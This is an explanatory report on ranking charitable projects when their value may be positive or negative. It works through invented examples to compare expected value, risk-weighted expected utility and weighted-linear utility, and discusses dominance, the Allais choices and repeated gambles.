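# Ranking interventions when decision theories disagree about whether they do good or harm

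## What does it mean for the sign of a project's value to be uncertain?

In prioritisation research, economists, philosophers and charitable funders study how to divide limited money and labour among projects that aim to do good. They usually compare projects by expected value, which is the average value of a project's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A funder can then rank the projects and fund them from the top down.

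Ranking projects is fairly straightforward when the worst a project can do is fail. But some projects can do harm. A clumsy campaign can turn the public against its own cause, and funding a dangerous technology can make the danger arrive sooner. Before ranking such a project, a funder has to decide the sign of its value, meaning whether the value is positive or negative. Two people may agree on the possible outcomes and their probabilities and still disagree about the sign, because they follow different rules for weighing a chance of harm.

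### Value and its baseline

A project's value is a comparison between two ways the world could go. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference an act makes as how much better the outcome is if the agent performs it than if she does nothing. Doing nothing is the baseline, with a value of 0. The numbers have no natural unit, but their ratios are meaningful, so an outcome at +10 improves on the baseline ten times as much as one at +1.

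The baseline, in which the agent does nothing, is complicated because other people still act. Greaves and colleagues imagine a child in danger of drowning, with space for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to make the rescue, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. If she pulls the child out, she can count a life saved as her own direct work. But her jump has negative value compared with staying on the bank, because the child would have been better off with Abdullah. Funders face the same problem. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes how the research organisation divides donations among charitable funds, notes that one funder's grant sometimes draws another funder in and sometimes crowds one out, and that the organisation has little data on what the others would have done.

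Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a project's value, even if the project stays the same. Suppose a funder who turns a project down always spends the money on something worth +1. Relative to that alternative, a project worth +0.5 is worth -0.5, although it is still better than leaving the money in the bank. The ranking of projects doesn't change, because every value drops by the same amount. Greaves and colleagues are unsure that "doing nothing" is clear enough to carry moral weight, and they accept the notion only for the sake of argument. Their worry is fair, since a foundation that makes no grants is still investing its endowment somewhere, but a sign needs some zero point. From here on, this report uses doing nothing, with the money unspent, as that zero point.

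### Expected value, and three invented projects

Thoma's *Decision Theory* represents a choice under uncertainty as a table. The rows are the agent's possible acts, the columns are states of the world she can't control, and each cell gives the outcome of an act in a state. In Thoma's example, the agent is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. If there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy, the expected value of living on it is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should go.

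Thoma's figures stand for how good each outcome is for the person choosing. The same sum works for the good a project does in the world, and the result is the project's expected value, or EV:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each v is the value of one possible outcome, measured from the baseline, and the p beside it is that outcome's probability. The probabilities add up to 1.

Three invented projects will serve as the running example. They cost the same, and a funder can also decline all of them.

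| Project | Good outcome | No effect | Harm | EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +1, for certain | – | – | 1 |
| Moderate | +10, probability 0.3 | 0, probability 0.6 | -2, probability 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Bold | +100, probability 0.1 | 0, probability 0.8 | -50, probability 0.1 | 5 |
| Doing nothing | – | 0, for certain | – | 0 |

The sum is 3 + 0 - 0.2 = 2.8 for Moderate and 10 + 0 - 5 = 5 for Bold. An EV is an average, so it need not be one of the possible results. Bold, for example, never yields 5, and it has an 80% chance of yielding nothing.

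### A chance of harm is not yet an uncertain sign

Bold's expected value is clearly positive, even though it has a one-in-ten chance of doing serious damage. Nobody knows in advance whether its outcome will be good or bad, but that is true of almost any ambitious project. A project's sign is uncertain in the sense that matters here only when, before the outcome is known, there is doubt about whether the project as a whole is good or bad.

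How easily such doubt arises depends on the probabilities and payoffs. If Bold's chance of success stays at 0.1 while its chance of harm grows at the expense of "no effect", its EV falls to 0 at a 0.2 chance of harm and to -5 at 0.3. Moderate's EV would be positive even if every failure did harm, since a 0.7 probability of -2 would still leave 3 - 1.4 = 1.6. A funder can therefore know the sign of Moderate's EV with little idea of how often it backfires, whereas the sign of Bold's could depend on that frequency.

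A wide range of estimates does not by itself leave the sign open. Someone who finds it equally credible that Bold's chance of harm is 0.05 or 0.25 can average the two to 0.15 and get a positive EV of 2.5. The sign can be open when she has no justified way to weigh one estimate against the other, a situation close to what Greaves calls complex cluelessness in *Cluelessness*.

In practice, grantmakers distinguish harm from failure. Effective Altruism Funds, for example, publishes risk profiles that describe only the chance that a grant will have little or no impact. It treats the risk that a grant will be significantly harmful, all things considered, as a separate matter, and its grantmakers aim to avoid harmful grants altogether. A donor who read such a profile would learn that Bold fails more often than Moderate but would learn nothing about the -50.

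The sign can also be wrong because of how the table groups outcomes. Thoma reports a distinction, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, between a "grand world" problem, which specifies everything relevant to the choice, and the "small world" problems that people actually solve by grouping outcomes together. Bold's "no effect" column groups outcomes this way and covers 80% of the probability. If those outcomes were worth -6.25 on average because of unlisted side effects, Bold's EV would be 0.

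Rare disasters are easy to leave out of such a table. Effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have) commonly claim that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that the reasons given for this claim can also support a matching claim, that a few projects do extreme harm. If they are right, a good record is weaker evidence that a type of project is beneficial than it seems, because one disaster can outweigh many successes. For example, ninety-nine successes at +1 each and one disaster at -200 add up to -101.

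### Facts, morality and decision theory

Suppose three people each value Bold at -5. The first thinks the chance of harm is 0.3. The second accepts 0.1 but thinks those who would be harmed matter three times as much as the table assumes. The third accepts the whole table but triples every harm before adding up, because she thinks a cautious person should. All three calculate 10 - 15, but their disagreements are of different kinds, and better evidence about what Bold does would settle only the first. In the opening post of a series on alternatives to maximising expected value, Rethink Priorities calls these three kinds of doubt empirical, normative and decision-theoretic.

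Even people who want the same thing can be unsure whether a project does good or harm, because they are unsure of its effects. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) shows how the case for funding nanotechnology reverses repeatedly as he considers more effects while holding values fixed. Nanotechnology promises better medicine and clean energy, which favors funding it, but it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, which counts against funding. If someone will develop it anyway, it may be better to fund responsible people to do so. But the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only leave less time to prepare. However, serious preparation may begin only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer, which argues for starting at once. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason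 to think he has reached the last one.

Moral doubt can remain even when all the facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government that knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect people. The tax would make people alive now worse off and, on balance, make future people better off, but the government doesn't know how to weigh one group's welfare against the other's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tax reduces present people's welfare by 3 units and increases future people's by 5. If a future person's welfare counts for w times a present person's, the tax is worth 5w - 3, which is positive when w is above 0.6 and negative when w is below 0.6.

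Moral uncertainty often changes the size of a project's value but not its sign. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, once estimated that campaigns for cage-free hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good, but no harm either, if chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way. But moral and factual uncertainty together can reverse the sign. A commenter in the online discussion *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* gives the example of persuading people to eat less beef. This seems to help animals, but the same people may eat chicken or fish instead, which takes many more animals for the same amount of meat. How bad that is depends on how much a chicken or a fish counts compared with a cow.

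Once the probabilities and values are settled, a decision theory is applied. Here, that means a rule that turns an option's possible outcomes and their probabilities into a verdict on the option. Maximising EV is one such rule. It is risk-neutral, so a 10% chance of -50 counts as exactly as bad as a certain -5. Other rules, including risk-weighted expected utility and weighted-linear utility, can give bad outcomes more weight. Rethink Priorities separates three attitudes that might lead someone away from risk neutrality: dread of the worst states of the world, reluctance to act when one's own action may achieve nothing or make things worse, and distrust of probabilities that rest on little evidence, usually called ambiguity aversion.

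Open Philanthropy argued for staying risk-neutral. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but a philanthropist who accomplishes nothing suffers no comparable penalty, so she can accept a high chance of failure in return for a chance of doing a great deal of good. This argument is persuasive if the fear is wasting money, but less so if the fear is doing harm, because Bold's -50 is much worse than accomplishing nothing.

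The three kinds of doubt are easy to confuse in a calculation. Rethink Priorities keeps them in separate inputs: simulated effects for each fund, moral weights for different creatures, and a risk profile that turns the spread of results into a score. Its staff give the example of a chicken that either has a 50% chance of suffering as much as a human or certainly suffers half as much. The expected benefit of helping it is the same in both cases, so a risk-neutral funder has no reason to care which description is right. A risk-averse funder does, because in the first case the help might do no good.

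Doubt about which rule to follow is decision-theoretic uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues count it as part of normative uncertainty in the broad sense and then leave it out of their book, on the ground that it would need a book of its own. (The phrase "decision theory" also covers the dispute between causal theories, which count only what an act brings about, and evidential theories, which count what it is evidence for as well; MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, deals with doubt between those two, and it is a separate matter from attitudes to risk and ambiguity.)

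### Why a mistake of sign is worse than a mistake of rank

A funder who picks Moderate when Bold is really worth 5 makes a mistake of rank. She gives up 2.2 units of value, but the world is still 2.8 better off than if she had kept her money. Suppose instead that she chooses Bold because she believes its chance of harm is 0.1, when it is really 0.3. Her choice then has an expected loss of 5, and she would have done better to spend nothing. If she funds ten projects like Bold, the expected loss grows to 50, whereas ten projects like Moderate would still have done good, though less than she might have managed. A funder rich enough to pay for every project worth doing would not need to rank them, but she would still need to know the sign of each project's value.

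Bostrom recommends a similar order for very large questions. He suggests first settling the sign of something, which he explains as "Do we want more or less of it?", and asking later how much anyone could change it. But he finds the sign of economic growth, one of the things on his list to evaluate, very difficult to tell.

Ranking good projects in the wrong order can still be a serious mistake. On Open Philanthropy's figures, a donor who values hens and humans equally and gives to global health forgoes 99.99% of the good her money could have done, a far greater loss than a slightly harmful grant would cause. Uncertainty about sign also doesn't imply that a funder should refuse every project that might do harm. The forum post *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* favours portfolios that are "robustly positive", meaning better in expectation than doing nothing under every worldview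 one finds plausible. Steady passes that test if all of those worldviews accept its value of +1. Whether Bold passes depends on which worldviews the funder finds plausible, and if Bold's expected value really is 5, a funder who chooses Steady instead gives up four-fifths of it.

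## How do expected value, risk-weighted and weighted-linear utility score the same gamble?

Bold has the highest expected value of the three projects, but many people would hesitate to fund it because of the harm it might do. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, and weighted-linear utility (WLU), which economists developed in the 1980s, can both account for this hesitation without changing the probabilities or payoffs. For a risk-neutral person, both rules give the same results as expected value. For a cautious person, both can give Bold a negative score, but they may differ on which of the other two projects is best.

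### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, introduces risk-weighted expected utility (REU) by calculating expected value in an unusual order. Her example is a trip to the beach, worth 2 in cold weather (probability 0.2), 3 in warm weather (0.4) and 6 in hot weather (0.4). The ordinary sum is 0.4 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 4. One can also start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement multiplied by its probability. The traveller is certain of at least 2, has a 0.8 chance of at least 1 more, and has a 0.4 chance of another 3, so the sum is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

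Written this way, the sum has an obvious place for an attitude to risk. Someone who cares most about how things go if they go badly might give the 0.8 chance of an extra unit a weight of only 0.64, and the 0.4 chance of the last three units a weight of 0.16. The trip is then worth 3.12 to her. Buchak sees no uniquely rational way to set these weights, so she leaves them to a risk function, r, which may differ from person to person. With the outcomes in order from the worst, v₁, to the best, vₙ:

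REU = v₁ + r(P₂)(v₂ - v₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(vₙ - vₙ₋₁)

Each P is the probability of doing at least as well as the outcome beside it. The function r must start at r(0) = 0, end at r(1) = 1 and never fall in between. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the expected value. If r curves below that line, as r(p) = p² does, the person is risk-avoidant in Buchak's terms, and the less likely they are to reach some level of value, the more steeply they discount it.

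With r(p) = p², the three projects score as follows:

- Steady: 1
- Moderate: -2 + 0.9² × 2 + 0.3² × 10 = -2 + 1.62 + 0.9 = 0.52
- Bold: -50 + 0.9² × 50 + 0.1² × 100 = -50 + 40.5 + 1 = -8.5

This reverses the ranking by expected value, and Bold is now worse than doing nothing. A project's REU under p² is the average you would get by running it twice, independently, and counting only the worse result. Bold has a 19% chance of doing harm at least once in two runs and only a 1% chance of succeeding both times.

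Weighting by p² gives the worse half of the possible outcomes three times the weight of the better half. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) reports Buchak's view that caring five times as much about the worse half is still reasonable, though close to the limit. The table covers different powers of p, from risk neutrality up to that limit.

| Risk function | Weight of worse half relative to better half | Steady | Moderate | Bold |
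|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 5 |
| p^1.25 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.97 | -0.55 |
| p^1.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.35 | -4.15 |
| p² | 3 | 1 | 0.52 | -8.5 |
| p^2.585 | 5 | 1 | -0.03 | -11.66 |

Bold becomes worse than doing nothing at a power of about 1.22. This is mild caution, since the worse half counts only a third more than the better half. Moderate stays the best of the three up to a power of about 1.68, where it too is slightly worse than doing nothing. So if we know only that a funder follows REU, we can't say much about which project she will choose, or even which ones she thinks do good, because that depends mostly on r.

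### Weighted-linear utility

Under REU, an outcome's weight depends on its rank and not on its size. The -2 in Moderate and the -50 in Bold are each the worst outcome of their project, each has a 10% chance, and each therefore gets a weight of 1 - 0.81 = 0.19. Someone might think this misses the point of being cautious, which is to take large harms more seriously than small ones. WLU ties the weight to how good the outcome is:

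WLU = (p₁w(x₁)x₁ + … + pₙw(xₙ)xₙ) / (p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ))

Each x is an outcome and w(x) is its weight, which must be positive. Dividing by the total weight ensures that a certain +1 still scores 1. In *Weighted Utility and Optimism/Pessimism*, Lehrer and Wang (2023) give a more general version, due to the economist Chew, in which each weight multiplies a utility u(x) instead of x. If w is the same for every outcome, the rule reduces to expected utility. Lehrer and Wang call a person pessimistic if w falls as outcomes get better.

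The weights here are 2 for every loss, 1 for zero and 0.5 for every gain, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Steady scores 1. For Moderate, the top of the fraction is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 - 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 1.1 and the bottom is 0.15 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.95, so the score is 1.16. For Bold, the top is 5 - 10 = -5 and the bottom is 0.05 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.05, so the score is -4.76.

| Rule | Steady | Moderate | Bold | Best project |
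|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV | 1 | 2.8 | 5 | Bold |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 1 | 0.52 | -8.5 | Steady |
| WLU, stepped weights | 1 | 1.16 | -4.76 | Moderate |

Three people who agree on every fact and every value would therefore fund three different projects, and two of them would pay to stop the third person's project. The two cautious scores for Bold differ because REU with p² counts the good outcome's 10% chance as 1%, while WLU counts it as 4.8% once its weights are scaled to add up to 1. Both count harm as if it had a 19% chance.

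The sign of a WLU score depends only on the numerator, because the denominator is always positive. Bold has a negative score whenever a loss of 50 has more than twice the weight of a gain of 100. The 80% chance of no effect moves the score closer to zero but can't change its sign.

Lehrer and Wang describe the weights as a distortion of perception, so that a pessimist overestimates the chance of bad outcomes. This may accurately describe how people behave, but it would be a poor defence of WLU as a rule for choosing well, because overestimating a chance is a mistake. To defend her weights, a funder has to say that she knows the chance of harm is 10% and cares more about what happens in that 10%.

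### Stochastic dominance, and a fault in the stepped weights

People should agree on some comparisons, however cautious or bold they are. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose Moderate had no chance of harm and yielded +10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. This safer version dominates the original. Its expected value is 3 rather than 2.8, and its REU under p² is 0.9 rather than 0.52. A dominated option can never have the higher REU, because r never falls as the probability rises. Lehrer and Wang cite a result from the 1960s that one option dominates another exactly when everyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more to less ranks it at least as high.

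Dominance is a safe way to rank options, but among these four it only ranks Steady above doing nothing. Moderate and Bold can each end up above or below zero, and above or below Steady's +1, so dominance doesn't rank either of them against any other option. The same will usually be true of any project whose sign is in dispute.

WLU respects dominance only if the weights meet a further condition, which the stepped weights don't. Suppose Bold's "no effect" outcomes were all slightly harmful, at -0.01 instead of 0. This change makes the project worse, but its score rises from -4.76 to -2.71. Those outcomes now count as losses, so their weight doubles, and because they are still much better than the project's average, the extra weight raises that average.

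Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, use a condition that rules this out. When utility is simply value, w(x)(x - y) must rise with x for every fixed y in the range of possible outcomes. This means improving an outcome must never reduce its weight so much that the option scores worse. The stepped weights fail this condition at y = -5, for example, because w(x)(x - y) is about 2 × 5 = 10 just below x = 0 and drops to 5 at x = 0.

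A smooth curve such as w(x) = 100/(100 + x) passes the test for all outcomes above -100. It also gives -50, 0 and +100 the weights 2, 1 and 0.5, so Bold's score is still -4.76, and its negative sign is not a result of the faulty steps. Moderate's score rises from 1.16 to 2.59 because a loss of 2 now has a weight of only 1.02. The curve gives small harms little extra weight and large harms much more, as WLU was meant to do.

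Without a condition on w, only a stronger kind of dominance is enough. Lehrer and Wang prove that every weighted utility favours one option over another exactly when the ratio of the first option's probability to the second's never falls as the outcomes get better. For pessimists the requirement is a little weaker. The better option must still dominate after we discard every outcome above a cut-off, wherever the cut-off lies. The original Bold fails this test against its slightly worse version, because discarding everything above -0.01 leaves the original with only its disaster and the altered version with mostly trivial harms.

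### Caution is not diminishing marginal utility

Economists usually explain caution about money by saying that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. That explanation is hard to apply to doing good. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, compares two ways of giving away $50. It can pay for surgery that is certain to cure one person of blindness, or support lobbying with a 1 in 100 chance of sparing 101 people from blindness. The expected values are 1 and 1.01. A donor may prefer the surgery, but not because extra cures are worth less, since Wilkinson finds it overwhelmingly plausible that each additional cure is equally valuable.

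Expected utility theory can still favor the cautious choice if an outcome's utility grows more slowly than its value. If 101 cures have a utility of 50, the lobbying has an expected utility of 0.5 and the surgery ranks higher. Utility then reflects both how good the outcome is and the donor's attitude to risk. REU represents these separately. It counts all 101 cures in full, and the lobbying scores only 101 × 0.01² = 0.0101 under the risk function p² because its probability is low.

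Readers can't always tell from a single set of scores which kind of caution produced it. WLU with the weight function 100/(100 + x) ranks gambles exactly as expected utility does with the utility function -1/(100 + x). Other weight functions, and every risk function except r(p) = p, allow patterns of choice that no utility function can reproduce.

### Rounding down small probabilities

Some people instead depart from expected value because they object to letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decide what they do. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) calls a decision theory fanatical if, for any sure gain and any chance of winning, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure gain, even if the gamble otherwise yields nothing. Expected value is fanatical, and so is REU under p². Squaring one in a million gives one in a trillion, but a large enough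 prize still makes up for the smaller weight.

The bluntest remedy is to set a threshold and treat any probability below it as zero. This doesn't change the scores of the three projects, since none of their outcomes has a probability below 10%, but it matters a great deal for rare disasters. If Steady had an additional one-in-a-million chance of -2 million, its expected value would fall from +1 to about -1. Under REU with p², its score would be about -3, because squaring nearly doubles the weight of a very rare worst case. A threshold of one in 100,000 would bring it back to +1. A funder might choose either rule over expected value out of prudence, but rounding down ignores the rare disasters that prudent people tend to worry about most, while REU gives them extra weight.

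The threshold is hard to defend. *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* points out that a chance of 1 in 100 billion might get no weight at all while a chance of 1.0000001 in 100 billion determines the decision, if the prize is large enough. The result also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. The rule ignores a disaster with a chance just above the threshold if an analyst lists it as two slightly different disasters, each half as likely. Rounding down also conflicts with dominance, because the rule gives Steady the same score as Steady with an added one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit, even though the second option dominates the first.

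### Allais choices and the independence axiom

The best-known evidence that people do not maximise expected utility comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the version Mogensen gives, someone draws one of 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| B | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| C | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1m | $1m |

People typically prefer B to A and C to D, but no utility function for money allows both preferences. Within each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever gamble one picks, so they cancel. On the remaining tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

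REU fits the pattern. If $5m is worth twice as much to someone as $1m, and r(p) = p², then A scores 0.990 and B scores 1, while C scores 0.020 and D scores 0.012, so REU ranks B above A and C above D. WLU also fits the pattern, for instance with weights of 10 on winning nothing, 1 on $1m and 0.8 on $5m, which satisfy Chew and Epstein's condition.

People here break the independence axiom, under which an option that is better than another stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Leonard Savage put a closely related principle at the centre of his theory and thought it self-evident once the choice is laid out in a table like the one above. Chew and Epstein note that people consistently break the independence axiom in replications with other sums and probabilities. That is good evidence about how people choose, but it is no more a reason to revise the axiom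 than consistent mistakes in arithmetic are a reason to revise arithmetic.

Buchak has to show that the choices are reasonable, not just common. She argues that the 89 shared tickets matter because they change what else might happen. Ticket 100 completes a guarantee of $1m in B, but in D it only adds one more winning ticket to a gamble that will probably pay nothing anyway. Someone who cares especially about how badly things could go has a reason to pay for the guarantee, but no comparable reason to pay for a slightly smaller chance of losing. Applying Savage's principle means comparing outcomes one ticket at a time, which leaves out the guarantee because it depends on all the tickets together. Stefánsson (2018) also argues that the strongest axiomatic case against moderate risk aversion depends on an assumption that anyone who thinks such risk aversion can be rational should doubt from the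 start.

Defenders of expected utility can also respond by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing when one could have had a sure million is worse than getting nothing after a long shot, because of the regret. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can be made to accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory accommodates. But as Thoma notes, if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, the axioms hardly rule anything out, unless some further principle limits which differences a rational person may care about. Redescription is also less convincing in philanthropy than in personal gambles. A funder who has done harm may well feel regret, but her regret is a small part of the value at stake when she is trying to do good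 for others.

REU and WLU both give up independence, but they keep different parts of what it implies. WLU keeps betweenness, the principle that tossing a coin to choose between two options can't be better than both or worse than both. REU violates betweenness. Under p², a certain +1 and a 50% chance of +4 both score 1, but a coin toss between them scores 0.75. As the Rethink Priorities piece notes, WLU gives up homotheticity, the principle that mixing the same chance of the worst outcome into two options doesn't change their ranking. With the stepped weights, a certain +1 and a 50% chance of +3 both score 1. If each project has only a half chance of going ahead, their scores become 0.33 and 0.43, so the riskier project ranks higher. A cautious funder can't avoid choosing between the two families by finding a rule that belongs to both. Chew and Epstein show that expected utility is the only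 theory that is both rank-dependent, as REU is, and consistent with betweenness.

### Being cautious on other people's behalf

The people who bear the risk of a charitable project are usually not the people who fund it, and Buchak bases a further argument for caution on this. Mogensen recounts her example of an acquaintance whose injury is either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave some pain either way, but never intense pain. If we don't know how the acquaintance feels about risk, it seems right to use ice. Buchak concludes that when we choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should adopt the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

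Mogensen doubts that this can support applying REU to a project's total value. Suppose two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function p², so the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, and each would rather keep 5. But the toss is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11, so someone who applies REU to the total sees no risk and accepts it. To respect their caution, she would have to score the gamble separately for each person and add the scores, which here means rejecting the toss even though it is certain to produce more total welfare.

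The scores for Moderate and Bold come from applying REU to totals. If Mogensen is right, a funder can't justify these scores by citing the caution of the people affected and must instead defend the claim that variation in the total is itself bad. That claim is harder to motivate than being cautious to spare an acquaintance intense pain.

### Changing one's mind partway

Breaking independence can also lead someone to abandon her own plan when choices come in stages. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² who preferred B to A learns whether her ticket is above 89 before she has to choose between the safe and the risky payout. Beforehand, the plan "take the safe million whatever happens" scores 1 and the plan "gamble if the ticket is above 89" scores 0.990, so she intends to play safe. Then her ticket turns out to be above 89. She can now have $1m for certain, or $5m with a chance of 10 in 11. The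 gamble scores 1.65 and the certain $1m scores 1, so she abandons her plan, even though she had allowed for this possibility when she made it. At the start, she would have paid a small fee to be bound to the plan.

A funder who releases grants in stages might approve a cautious programme as a whole, then find the risky option better at each review. This never happens to an expected utility maximiser. One answer is resolute choice, which means picking the best overall plan and sticking to it even when a later step looks wrong in isolation. This stops the reversals, but it requires the funder to turn down the option she now scores higher. Resolute choice is also a premise of the strongest practical argument against risk aversion.

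### Repeated gambles

That argument starts from the fact that everyone makes more than one risky decision. If a funder backs many independent projects, good and bad luck tend to cancel, and her average result gets close to the average expected value. So even a cautious funder should want the long series of high-EV gambles. If she is resolute, she should then choose the high-EV option every time, and her caution makes no practical difference. Wilkinson adapts the argument from Thoma (2019) and sets it out to resist it.

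The argument is strong for Bold. Under p², n independent copies of Bold score roughly 5n - 19.7√n. This total becomes positive at about 16 copies, and it exceeds the score of an equal number of Steadys at about 25 and of Moderates at about 60. A foundation that makes sixty such grants would do best by its own cautious standard to fund only Bolds, even though it scores a single Bold at -8.5.

The number of repetitions needed depends heavily on the gamble. In Wilkinson's blindness case, a donor with the risk function p² would favour the lobbying only after roughly 320,000 rounds, far more than any donor will get through. Wilkinson reckons that as few as 11 would be enough, but that doesn't fit his formula. Eleven rounds of surgery score 11, while eleven rounds of lobbying score only about 1.1 because they have about a 10% chance of any success. The long-run argument is weakest for long shots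 whose expected value is only slightly higher than the safe option's.

Wilkinson grants that something like the argument's mathematical core is correct. He proves that, for many utility functions, if one option has a strictly higher expected value than another, the cautious theory agrees with expected value once the choice is repeated enough times. He says this agreement can fail when the options have equal expected values (such as a certain +1 and a 50% chance of +2), when the stakes are unusually high, when the proof doesn't cover the person's risk attitude, or when she is near the end of her life and has few decisions left to average over. The equivalent for a foundation would be that it is about to close. He also regards resolute choice as controversial, and without it, a conclusion about the whole series doesn't establish one about the single decision.

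Independence between the gambles is a further assumption, and funders often have reason to doubt it. Sixty grants in one field may all rest on the same theory of what helps, and if that theory is wrong, they may all do harm. In the extreme case where every Bold succeeds or fails with the others, sixty of them amount to one gamble sixty times as large, so repetition does not reduce the risk. Under p², they score 60 × -8.5 = -510.

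## Does it matter whether risk is counted in the world or in the difference one makes?

Bold's cautious score of -8.5 comes from listing the changes the project might make and giving most weight to the worst of them. This is called difference-making risk aversion. A cautious funder could instead list the ways the whole world might turn out, with Bold and without it, and give most weight to the worst of those, whoever is responsible for them. This is avoiding-the-worst risk aversion. People often confuse the two, but a project can score positively under one and negatively under the other.

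Buchak has an example that brings this out. A donor lives in an area with a 30% chance of a major earthquake in the next 50 years. She can give to a food bank, which will almost certainly do some good, or pay for earthquake preparedness kits, which do much more good if the earthquake comes and much less if it doesn't. To put invented numbers on this, let the area be worth 100 without an earthquake and 0 with one. The food bank adds 2 either way. The kits add 6 in an earthquake and otherwise do slight harm, -1, because the campaign frightens people for nothing. With r(p) = p²:

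| Option | Earthquake | No earthquake | EV | REU of the difference | Gain in REU of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food bank | +2 | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Kits | +6 | -1 | 1.1 | -0.37 | 2.57 |

The difference made by the kits scores -1 + 0.3² × 7 = -0.37, so a donor who is cautious about her own effects would rather keep her money. The world with the kits is worth 6 or 99, which scores 6 + 0.7² × 93 = 51.57, against 49 if she gives nothing. A donor who is cautious about the world therefore prefers the kits even to the food bank, although the kits have a lower expected value. The kits act as insurance because they do their good in the state where things are going badly, and a list of differences doesn't show how well things are going in each state.

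Funders build caution about their own effects into their calculations. For example, some risk profiles in Rethink Priorities' 2026 grant model give significant extra weight to avoiding harm.

### A future that is either good or lost

The gap is widest for work on preventing human extinction. Suppose the future is either good, with value V and probability p, or lost, with value 0. The REU of the world is then r(p)V. An action that changes the probability of a good future by d has these effects:

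Change in EV = dV

Change in REU = [r(p + d) - r(p)]V

Because r is increasing, the changes in REU and EV always have the same sign. (Buchak leaves open whether r may have flat stretches. If it does, REU can stay the same while EV changes, but the two can't change in opposite directions.) So however cautious someone is about the world, she can't think an action harmful if it makes a good future more likely.

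Someone who is risk-averse about the world may still disagree with an expected-value maximizer about how much preventing extinction is worth. If she weights a probability p as p², a small increase d in the probability of a good future with value V is worth about 2pdV to her. That is 1.4 times its expected value if p is 0.7, but a fifth of it if p is 0.1. Her caution therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction if survival is likely and weakens it if extinction is likely.

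Now apply the same risk function to the difference made. A project has a one-in-a-million chance, q, of turning a lost future into a good one. It also has some chance, h, of doing the reverse, and otherwise it changes nothing. The REU of the difference is

V[-1 + (1 - h)² + q²] ≈ V(q² - 2h)

This is negative once h is above q²/2, or about 5 in 10 trillion. The expected value and the gain in the REU of the world both stay positive until the chance of harm reaches one in a million, which is two million times higher. Nobody could show that a project's chance of backfiring is below 5 in 10 trillion, so in practice this attitude rules out every long shot of this kind. Even a one-in-ten chance of success does not make up for a chance of equal harm above about 1 in 200.

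Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, who accepts that reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value but gives her $1,000 to global health, because the chance that her money prevents extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. People in her position often say they are avoiding risk. Greaves and colleagues point out that this explains the choice only if the risk they mean is that of making no difference. Aversion to bad outcomes for the world might seem to favour extinction work, though Greaves and colleagues add that it can favour either option.

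### A small project in an uncertain world

Steady, Moderate and Bold can also be scored by what they do to the world as a whole. Suppose the value of everything else is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000, and doesn't depend on which project the funder picks. Under p², the scores are:

| Project | EV | REU of the difference | Gain in REU of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 1 |
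| Moderate | 2.8 | 0.52 | 2.78 |
| Bold | 5 | -8.5 | 3.82 |

The funder is just as cautious in the last two columns, but counting risk in the world restores the ranking by expected value. Bold's loss of 50 is as likely to come in a good world as in a bad one, and it is small compared with the existing uncertainty. If the range of background values were narrower than about 200, Bold's score would turn negative again. Whether a grant's score is positive or negative can therefore depend on how unsure the funder is about matters the grant doesn't affect, which is odd but follows from caring about the total value of the world.

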